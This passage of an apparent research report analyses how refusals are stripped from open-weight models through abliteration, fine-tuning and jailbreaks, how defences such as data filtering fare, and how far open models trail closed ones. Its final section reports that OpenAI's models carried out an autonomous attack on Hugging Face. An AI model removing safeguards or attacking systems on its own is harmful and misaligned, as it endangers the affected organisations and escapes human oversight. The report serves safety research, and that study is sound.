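ART and ReFAT both train a model to keep refusing after ablation. ART did well against the standard edit but much less well against the automated search, and prefilling worked better against it than against the undefended model. ReFAT hardly helped against either edit. Nearly half of AMRA's answers were incoherent. Its harm score was excellent, but a judge that looks only for harmful content will rate gibberish as safe.

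INSEP had the highest overall score on all eight models, averaging 0.80, while the undefended models averaged 0.47. This is the best published result against abliteration among these defences, but it comes from INSEP's inventors, and nobody else appears to have tested the method. The inventors didn't test it against harmful fine-tuning or against attackers who optimise a new direction on the defended model itself, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on ordinary models. DDO appeared too late for them to include.

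### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All of these defences try to stop an attacker from reaching something the model has already learned. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from ever learning it. If that works, an attacker who removes the model's refusals should get a model that is willing to help with a dangerous subject but doesn't know enough to do so.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this with models they trained from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

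The filter works in two stages. Software first searches each document for terms on a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 papers on relevant subjects. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those that seem to concern dangerous biology. The two stages together used less than 1% as much computation as training.

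The researchers also tested a cruder version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged. It discarded 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The less strict version used the classifier only in that final stage.

The team tested what the models had learned with the biosecurity questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, so a model can do fairly well without knowing any biology. To correct for this, the team made two tests. The first used 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. The second used 1,076 questions and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance on the second test, and their general abilities were no worse than the unfiltered model's.

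The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The models remained substantially resistant, and the team estimates that filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with earlier defences.

Harmless fine-tuning, which had exposed hidden knowledge in models protected by TAR and RepNoise, did not change the filtered models' scores. In the same experiment, it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. This is the best evidence that filtering keeps a model from learning the knowledge instead of hiding it, since training on unrelated text can only uncover knowledge that the model already has.

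Altering the filtered models' activations directly worked better than expected as an attack, but it helped them only with the multiple-choice questions and not with the test that hid the alternatives. The researchers suspect that it taught the models test-taking tricks rather than biology. They also tried to improve on filtering by adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This didn't help and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the subject.

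### Is 10,000 steps enough?

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot. An attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. Their attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 per GPU per hour. It used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training.

Attackers may find it harder to obtain the training text than to pay for the computing. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with a ready-made collection from the team behind WMDP, which spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Based on this, they estimate that a good set of training documents might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. A collection of truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble.

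That estimate is speculative. The $200,000 also paid for the test questions and for datasets on other subjects, and an attacker might need fewer or less carefully chosen documents. If somebody publishes the collection or the retrained model, later attackers won't have to pay for it again. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether the need for data would seriously hold attackers back.

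The models' size is another reason for caution. They were trained only until the unfiltered one could answer half of the original biosecurity questions, and they are weaker than other open models of similar size. A larger model may infer more of the missing knowledge from the harmless science that remains in its training data, or learn it from fewer documents. Multiple-choice questions also don't measure whether a model could help somebody carry out a real project.

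### When the attacker supplies the information

A model can use a fact it never learned if the attacker puts that fact in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. A search tool could find such information for the model, so the attacker wouldn't have to know which paper to look for.

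Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using such passages, so the two defences complement each other. But an attacker can remove circuit breaking by fine-tuning, and none of the models resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. If one web search returns the answer, the model adds little, because the attacker could have read the page without it. The danger is greater if a task involves finding, judging and combining many sources. But human experts do this better than novices, so a model that knows no virology may be bad at researching it. Casper and colleagues think this is plausible but know of no direct test on large models.

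### What filtering costs legitimate users

Knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon often has peaceful uses too. The WMDP questions cover viral vectors, for example, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. A filter that removes this material makes the model less useful to those researchers as well as to an attacker.

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too many documents rather than too few. In the final stage of training, their word list flagged 9.36% of documents, while their classifier flagged only 4.96% for removal. So nearly half of what the cruder word list filtered out was acceptable by the researchers' own standard.

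They found no loss of ability on general tests or on high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of these comparisons because those subjects overlap too much with what they were trying to remove. That is a reasonable way to check for accidental damage in other subjects, but it doesn't measure the loss to vaccine researchers, who would notice it most.

A provider that hosts its own model could partly make up for the missing documents by giving trusted customers access to a database of them. The model's ability to use supplied information, which attackers can exploit, would then help those customers. A developer that releases the weights can't restrict access this way, because anyone can connect the model to any database.

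Cybersecurity may be harder to filter than biology because defenders need to understand attacks to stop them, and both sides use much of the same programming knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. They also cite work suggesting that filters work better when they remove a whole field than when they target a narrow topic within it.

Filtering doesn't seem to protect refusals either. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text, and found that they weren't consistently better at resisting fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that a small model with safety built into its pre-training also became much more harmful after simple attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful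 requests doesn't depend on any particular facts. If they are right, a model trained on filtered data could still write a threatening letter, even if filtering kept it from learning how to culture a virus.

### Has the best defence become more expensive to break?

Between 2024 and 2026, research on refusal safeguards showed little sign of converging on one that survives changes to the weights. RepNoise failed against repeated runs of an attack that its developers had already tried. SEAM, released a year later, failed against abliteration, an older attack whose cost Arditi and colleagues had put at less than $5 for a much larger model.

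INSEP may have made abliteration considerably harder, but that doesn't raise c(n) if another kind of attack is already easier. ART, for example, made abliteration less effective but left fine-tuning as effective as before. We can't know whether INSEP has raised c(n) until somebody fine-tunes a model protected by it.

There is better evidence of progress on safeguards that withhold knowledge. In outside tests, earlier defences lasted several hundred fine-tuning steps at most. The filtered models of 2025 lasted 10,000 in their developers' own test, which would be a large increase in one year if the tests are comparable. But TAR, one of the earlier defences, was said to last 5,000 steps before outsiders tested it, and no outside team appears to have attacked the filtered models in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute considers data curation one of the two most important techniques for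 managing the risks of open models, but it helped to produce the 2025 result.

Even so, the filtering result seems likely to hold up better than TAR's did. A cleverer attacker could make better use of the same 10,000 steps, but would still have to teach the model the biology that was filtered out. Filtering could therefore keep the cost of an attack from falling to almost nothing, as the cost of attacking TAR did, although the computing might never cost more than a few hundred dollars for a model of this size.

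Filtering training data also makes attacks harder only if developers do it for the models they release. Some say they do, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Casper and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. They know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release, so most releases have no published figure to measure a trend from.

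## What can a model still do after its refusals are removed?

A model usually keeps most of its abilities after attackers remove its refusals. A clumsy edit can seriously damage those abilities, but attackers can try another edit or download a version someone else has made. Removing refusals adds no abilities, so how dangerous the edited model is depends mainly on what the original could do.

### Compliance and competence

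A model helps with a harmful task only if it answers and the answer is right. For a request chosen at random,

P(useful answer) = P(the model answers) × P(the answer is right, given that the model answers).

The first factor measures compliance, and the second measures competence. A refusal rate reflects only compliance, so a broken model that answers every request with nonsense has a refusal rate of zero.

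Counting refusal phrases is unreliable even as a measure of compliance. It overstated the effect of ablation in Llama-3 8B, but *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) found that it can also understate compliance. Across 900 answers to harmful prompts, a keyword count classified 72.2% as non-refusals, while a trained classifier classified 95.7% that way. Most of the answers on which they disagreed contained a disclaimer but still responded to the request. Neither method checked whether the answers were correct.

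Many automatic judges have had a similar weakness. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the judge used in TamperBench, found that most earlier judges gave high scores to models that were willing to answer but unable to say anything useful. It scored 37 jailbreaks for usefulness as well as willingness, and they usually did much worse than their inventors had reported.

Checking whether a harmful answer is correct takes expert knowledge. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless subjects. They got versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, attacked them, and marked the answers against known solutions. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy that an attack destroys:

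T = (accuracy before − accuracy under attack) / accuracy before,

where the accuracy under attack covers only the questions that the model answered. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request had a tax of up to 91% on school mathematics. At that rate, a model that could solve 94% of the problems would get about 8% right.

Fine-tuning got the models to answer again with little loss of accuracy. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the researchers had only just trained the models to refuse, and they used correct answers on the same subject to undo that training.

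Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimated compliance and competence together by multiplying the share of harmful biology questions that a model answered by its accuracy on WMDP's harmless biosecurity questions. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy rose with model size from about 55% to 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful questions, but those with safeguards removed answered up to 95%.

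At 95% compliance, the product is 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. With their refusals intact, most models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. A developer that tests only the released version would miss the growing difference between small and large models. The product is only a rough estimate, since a model might do worse on harmful questions than on the harmless ones used in their place.

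### What abliteration does to mathematics

Young compared several abliteration tools on models with 7 billion to 15 billion weights. One tool searches automatically for the best edit, and two others make a single edit without a search. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, for the three models with complete results from before and after the edits.

| Model | Before editing | After automated search | After first single edit | After second single edit |
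|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% | 70.5% |

The changes ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8, both on Yi. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gain could be chance, but the loss is far too large to be. Scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense changed by at most 1.6 points, so those tests alone would not have revealed most of the damage.

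Math scores may fall more because one wrong step can spoil an answer. If every problem took five independent steps, Yi's scores would correspond to getting each step right 93.4% of the time before the edit and 87.8% afterwards. A drop of less than six points per step would lower the overall score by nearly 19 points. Harmful projects with many steps could be just as sensitive to small drops in accuracy, although Young didn't test any.

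Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share parts of the model. Any overlap seems avoidable, because the published edits of Qwen3.8 and Olmo 3.1 removed nearly all refusals with almost no loss of ability. The single edits of Yi are weaker evidence. They left its mathematics intact, but Young reports refusal rates only for the automated search, so the single edits may have done less damage because they removed fewer refusals.

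An attacker can't easily predict how much an edit will damage a model's abilities from how much it changes ordinary answers. The automated search changed the first-word probabilities of harmless answers most in Mistral (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.317), yet Mistral lost almost no accuracy in mathematics. DeepSeek changed least (0.043) but lost 4.5 points of mathematics accuracy. An attacker who wants to preserve mathematical ability therefore has to test it directly, which takes little effort.

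### Willingness without skill in security tasks

Removing refusals helps little if the model wasn't already good at the task. Isaac and Gervais (2026) tested this in *Ablating Safety* on three small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 3 billion weights. They gave each model 30 legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and 10 requests for help with misuse.

Erasing a single refusal direction raised the average score on the security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a test that gave ten misuse requests to each of three models, unsafe compliance rose from 3 of 30 answers (0.10) to 14 (0.47).

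The small gain doesn't show that the edit harmed the models' skills. They had refused only 17% of the security tasks beforehand, and the edit reduced this to 11%. If a refusal scores zero and the newly answered tasks went as well as the others, the expected gain is

0.06 × 0.46 / 0.83 ≈ 0.03,

close to the 0.04 that Isaac and Gervais observed. Most of the failures were failures of skill, which removing refusals couldn't fix.

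Fine-tuning on 240 examples of security work raised the score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at only 0.13. Some of that gain may come from learning what kind of answer scores well. The researchers checked four repair tasks by running the code, and the fine-tuned model solved two while the original solved one. Still, an attacker with the weights can both remove a model's refusals and train it for a task.

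The unsafe answers may also have been useless, because the scoring counted an answer as unsafe if the model did not refuse and used procedural language, whether or not the procedure would work. The results also depended on the edit. Erasing four directions together raised the security score to 0.51 but left unsafe compliance at 0.10. In an earlier trial on fewer tasks, erasing one direction lowered all three models' security scores. Because the study used so few prompts and such small models, it is better evidence that compliance and skill can change separately than of how much either would change in a leading model.

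### Side effects where there is nothing to refuse

Abliteration can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to harm. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) asked the original and abliterated versions of one Gemma 4 model and one Qwen3 model to predict whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the coming week. Each version made five predictions per share each week for 18 weeks. The four versions made 21,600 predictions in total and never refused.

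Given the same information, the abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had predicted greater optimism, which makes the finding more convincing. Fafuła also predicted that the originals would state very low confidence more often, but that prediction failed because hardly any of the models ever did.

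After abliteration, average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Both models used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own decisions. Both still followed the required format, and Qwen did as well as before on every instruction-following check. Gemma named a specific event or price that would change its mind 85% of the time, down from 95%.

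None of the models had any skill at predicting the market, so the experiment can't show whether the edits made their judgement worse. Fafuła also tested only one published edit of each model, both from the same publisher, and another edit might have different side effects. The design also doesn't separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of changing the weights in general.

Legitimate users have reason to test an abliterated model for shifts like these before relying on it. The shifts give little protection against misuse, since an over-optimistic model can still explain a dangerous procedure correctly.

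### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Attackers can also train an open model to get better at harmful work, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how far such an attacker could get (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

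The researchers first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on difficult science questions. They then trained two versions to do as well as possible in one field each, the first in biology, with access to a web browser, and the second in cybersecurity.

OpenAI tested whether either version would reach the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had rated below High, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals. The table combines these results with the expert scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model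 Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts and level with the other open models |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (experts' most common answers) | Below the experts and about level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert) | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
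| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | Below the experts and o3, above the other open models |

The released model scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused them all, so much of the improvement on that test came from removing the refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

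The cybersecurity training achieved little. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3. No model completed any of the five simulated attacks on a computer network without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It failed mostly through general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them.

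OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach High in either field, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already did about as well as gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

### What the test left open

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations. It considers that OpenAI carried out five of the six most urgent ones and only part of the sixth, a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check many of the scores but not the conclusion OpenAI drew from them.

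The review had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for what it published. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise, or what might happen if a better-funded group, such as a biology company, retrained gpt-oss extensively and published the result.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training data were limited, their software for running the model was simple, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. They also didn't fine-tune the other open models. This omission probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't weaken the claim that similar models were already available.

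But that claim depends on which open models were already available. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and OpenAI relied on them when it concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. If every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, small steps can add up to dangerous ability without any single release seeming to matter. Wallace and colleagues make this point and recommend also considering a model's absolute ability. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach High if progress continues.

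Developers have since released stronger open models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. The gpt-oss result is not evidence of how dangerous those models could become after similar training.

### Does the loss of ability shrink?

For jailbreaks that use only prompts, early evidence suggested that better models would not help the attacker. Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about as high for Llama 3.1 405B as for the 8B version. A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the tax was clearly lower for Anthropic's more capable models. The paper tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%.

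The choice of jailbreaks may explain much of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hid the request in a code, which the weaker Claude models often couldn't decode. A model that can read the code recovers the original question, whereas an attack that rewords the question may lose information that even a very capable model can't recover.

How much ability a jailbroken model loses depends on the attacker's method as well as the model. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute that got 92% to 100% of harmful requests past the classifiers on the three Claude models that had them. The loss may be larger on longer projects. In a preliminary test on a task that required the model to act over many steps, some of the jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers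 not to count on a meaningful loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe.

An attacker with the weights sacrifices even less of the model's ability, because there is no filter to fool and so no need for codes or elaborate prompts. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a judge typically rated fine-tuned Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 points lower than the original models' answers. The gap was smaller for larger models, and abliteration barely changed answer quality at any size they tested. TamperBench offers similar evidence, since its attacks still worked under a limit on how much ability the model could lose.

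The ability a model loses when its refusals are removed therefore protects mainly against attackers who use a poor method and don't check the result. That protection seems to be shrinking as models grow and methods improve, although nobody has measured it over several generations of open models with their refusals removed. The limits OpenAI found in gpt-oss were mostly limits of the model itself, and each stronger open release gives attackers a better starting point.

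## Do stripped open models undercut the safeguards on closed ones?

Stripped open models undercut the safeguards on closed models for any task that both can do. Someone who wants harmful help has little reason to spend days jailbreaking a well-defended service if a model without refusals can do the same job. But closed models are still about three to eight months ahead on most recent measurements, and during that time their safeguards protect abilities that no downloadable model has. Stealing a closed model's weights would end that protection at once.

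### The cheapest adequate route

Suppose a harmful task needs a model with an ability of at least A. Let q(i) be the ability of model i, and let k(i) be the full cost of getting harmful help from it, including the cost of evading its safeguards and running it. The attacker's cheapest route costs

C(A) = the minimum of k(i) over all models with q(i) ≥ A.

If the best stripped open model has ability Q and costs K to use, then C(A) is at most K for any task with A ≤ Q. Better safeguards on closed models can raise C(A) only for tasks that are too hard for the open model.

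Suppose it costs $20,000 to evade a closed model's safeguards and $500 to use a stripped open model. If the closed model's developer doubles the cost of a jailbreak, an attacker whose task the open model can handle still pays $500. Only an attacker who needs the more capable closed model pays the extra $20,000.

These numbers are invented because nobody has measured both costs for the same task. FAR.AI's jailbreak prices can't be used for the first cost, since they measure the effort of searching for an attack and can't be compared directly with the cost of running an open model.

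The argument also assumes, not quite correctly, that attackers know their options and that a model either can or can't do a given task. A better model may succeed more often at a task that a weaker one can sometimes do, so some attackers would pay more for it. Others use the chatbot they already have. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence even with safeguards in place. A closed model's safeguards can still stop or expose those people, even if other models would help them.

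### How easy stripped models are to get

Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. The figure counts listings, so it may include several versions of the same model, and it doesn't show how many people use them. Still, someone who wants a stripped model can usually download one without knowing how to make it.

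Stripped models have also become easier to make, because software now automates the edit and can finish within minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can use this software. However, a laptop that cheap could run only a small model.

Customers can also rent a stripped model. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report from September 2026, describes a company that sells access to such models through a web browser or an API. They include a version of GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open models. The company says it wants to help defenders imitate attackers, and it offers customers a filter for setting their own limits. The company had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

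A service like this removes the need for expensive hardware, but its provider could monitor or ban users, and a court could order the service to close. Someone who runs a private copy isn't subject to these controls.

### A test of models on terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, compared stripped models with ordinary ones in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open and four closed. Two of the open models were stripped versions that other people had published.

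The testers drew up a list of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and used 26 of them in the pilot. They put each request to the models with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be doing research. They gave each prompt to every model once, without jailbreaks or follow-up questions. To judge whether an answer gave real help, they compared it with what a competent person could find by searching the web.

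The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across the whole sample, models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of the time, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what a web search would provide.

The difference between stripped and ordinary models varied with the subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, so removing refusals could make a large difference. But they complied with around two thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning and autonomous operations, so an attacker often wouldn't need a stripped model or a jailbreak for those. Compliance also depended on the stated purpose, rising from 17% for openly harmful requests to 42% for the same requests presented as research.

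Anthropic's closed model Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, had the best results, with the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. An open model can therefore refuse as reliably as a closed one until someone edits it.

The pilot provides little evidence about how competent stripped models are. It included only two of them, with about 90 answers each if the testers divided the prompts evenly, and a model that complies may still give a wrong answer. The pilot's overall rates probably understate what a persistent user could get from ordinary models, because the testers tried each prompt only once. The rates also depend on which 26 kinds of misuse the testers chose. Including more questions about explosives would have produced more refusals.

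### How far open models are behind

If a stripped open model can do whatever an attacker needs, the argument that attackers will take the easiest route applies in full. How often that happens depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones in capability, which researchers usually measure in months.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that the best open model it had tested, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute trusts the second comparison less because it rests on fewer tests, and because a model with enough hacking skill may still stall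 if it can't manage a long project.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 soon overtook GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the same 32-step simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times.

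The gap was wider in a test of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The best closed models took full control on an average of 20, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

The closed models' advantage is smaller for an attacker than these comparisons suggest. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure what they could do, but the public gets them with those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards, by contrast, did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

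By October, open models had nearly caught up with April's closed models on a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 165 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both from April. In July, the UK AI Security Institute had said those two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and had warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat them. GLM-5.3 came close to the two models on Epoch AI's index, but the top closed score had risen to 171 by then. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

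Others have measured the gap in different ways. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, estimated it for offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that a US government assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered science, mathematics and software as well as cybersecurity. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, based its estimate on how long a task models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

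| Measured by | Date | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | April 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Spring 2026 | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
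| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from when researchers start and stop the clock. If s(t) is the best open model's score on day t, and f(s) is the first day on which a public closed model reached the score s, the gap on day t is

L(t) = t − f(s(t)).

Until somebody releases a better open model, s(t) stays the same and the gap grows by a day each day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although its score and the closed model it had matched were the same. The British estimate compares release dates, while Epoch AI's counts back from October, so the rise from 4–7 months to 6–7 is not evidence that open models fell further behind.

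General scores can also be misleading about a particular danger. In the American assessment, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the leading models in mathematics but did much worse in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. None of these estimates covers biology separately. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is better evidence there, but it is now more than a year old.

It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. The British figures suggest it is shrinking in cybersecurity. On general ability, new open models have come out two to six months behind, with no obvious trend. Raschka finds that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026.

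### Time to prepare

The gap gives defenders what the UK AI Security Institute calls preparation time. When a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw, companies with access can use it to look for such flaws in their own systems and repair them. A few months later, an open model will probably be able to do the same, and anyone will be able to run it without safeguards.

A closed model's safeguards matter most in those months, because attackers have no open model to use instead. If attackers can jailbreak the closed model within a day, defenders have almost no head start. A developer can lengthen the head start by giving defenders the model before releasing it to the public, as Anthropic did for some organisations with Mythos 5.

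Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly defenders can act. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A browser can update itself within days, but many organisations take far longer to replace old software. The same few months would help less against a biological threat if the defence were a new vaccine or a change to how laboratories screen orders.

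### Does the closed frontier's lead protect the most dangerous abilities?

Some people think the danger is overstated because the most capable models remain closed. This is a good argument for tasks at the limit of what models can do. In the Kimi K3 test, the best open model couldn't have given an attacker a working exploit for a new browser vulnerability. But the argument weakens over time, because open models may gain abilities by next summer that only closed models have today. It also doesn't apply to tasks that open models can already do.

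Developers of open models could choose to keep them behind other models in dangerous subjects. Moonshot says it removed cyber-related material from the data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro because it aims not to release an open model with stronger cyber abilities than every existing model, open or closed. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions.

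The filtered version therefore failed about twice as many tasks (19.0% instead of 9.5%). It still did better than the previous Kimi, so the filtering removed only part of the improvement. The comparison doesn't show how much of the missing skill an attacker could restore by further training. Restoring it may be easier in cybersecurity than in biology because Moonshot kept the model's general coding ability.

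### Who can run a large model?

The best open models are too large for most people to run at home. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Models that fit on less hardware are weaker. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The models that someone can run on an ordinary computer are therefore much further behind the closed frontier than the table suggests.

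Hosted services largely remove this obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices are for ordinary versions, and a seller of stripped models might charge more, but ten times the DeepSeek V4-Pro price would still be less than $12.

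So the need for hardware mainly hinders people who insist on running a large model privately. A state or an organised criminal group could probably pay for the hardware. A lone attacker has to choose between running a smaller model privately and using the best model through a company that can see the requests.

### The benefits of open weights

Open models also help defenders and researchers. An organisation can run one on its own computers without sending data to anyone, and the developer can't change or withdraw it later. Some safety research needs access to a model's weights. Nearly everything known about the refusal direction, for instance, comes from experiments on open models.

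A recent attack shows how open models can help in an emergency. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). OpenAI later revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defence, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

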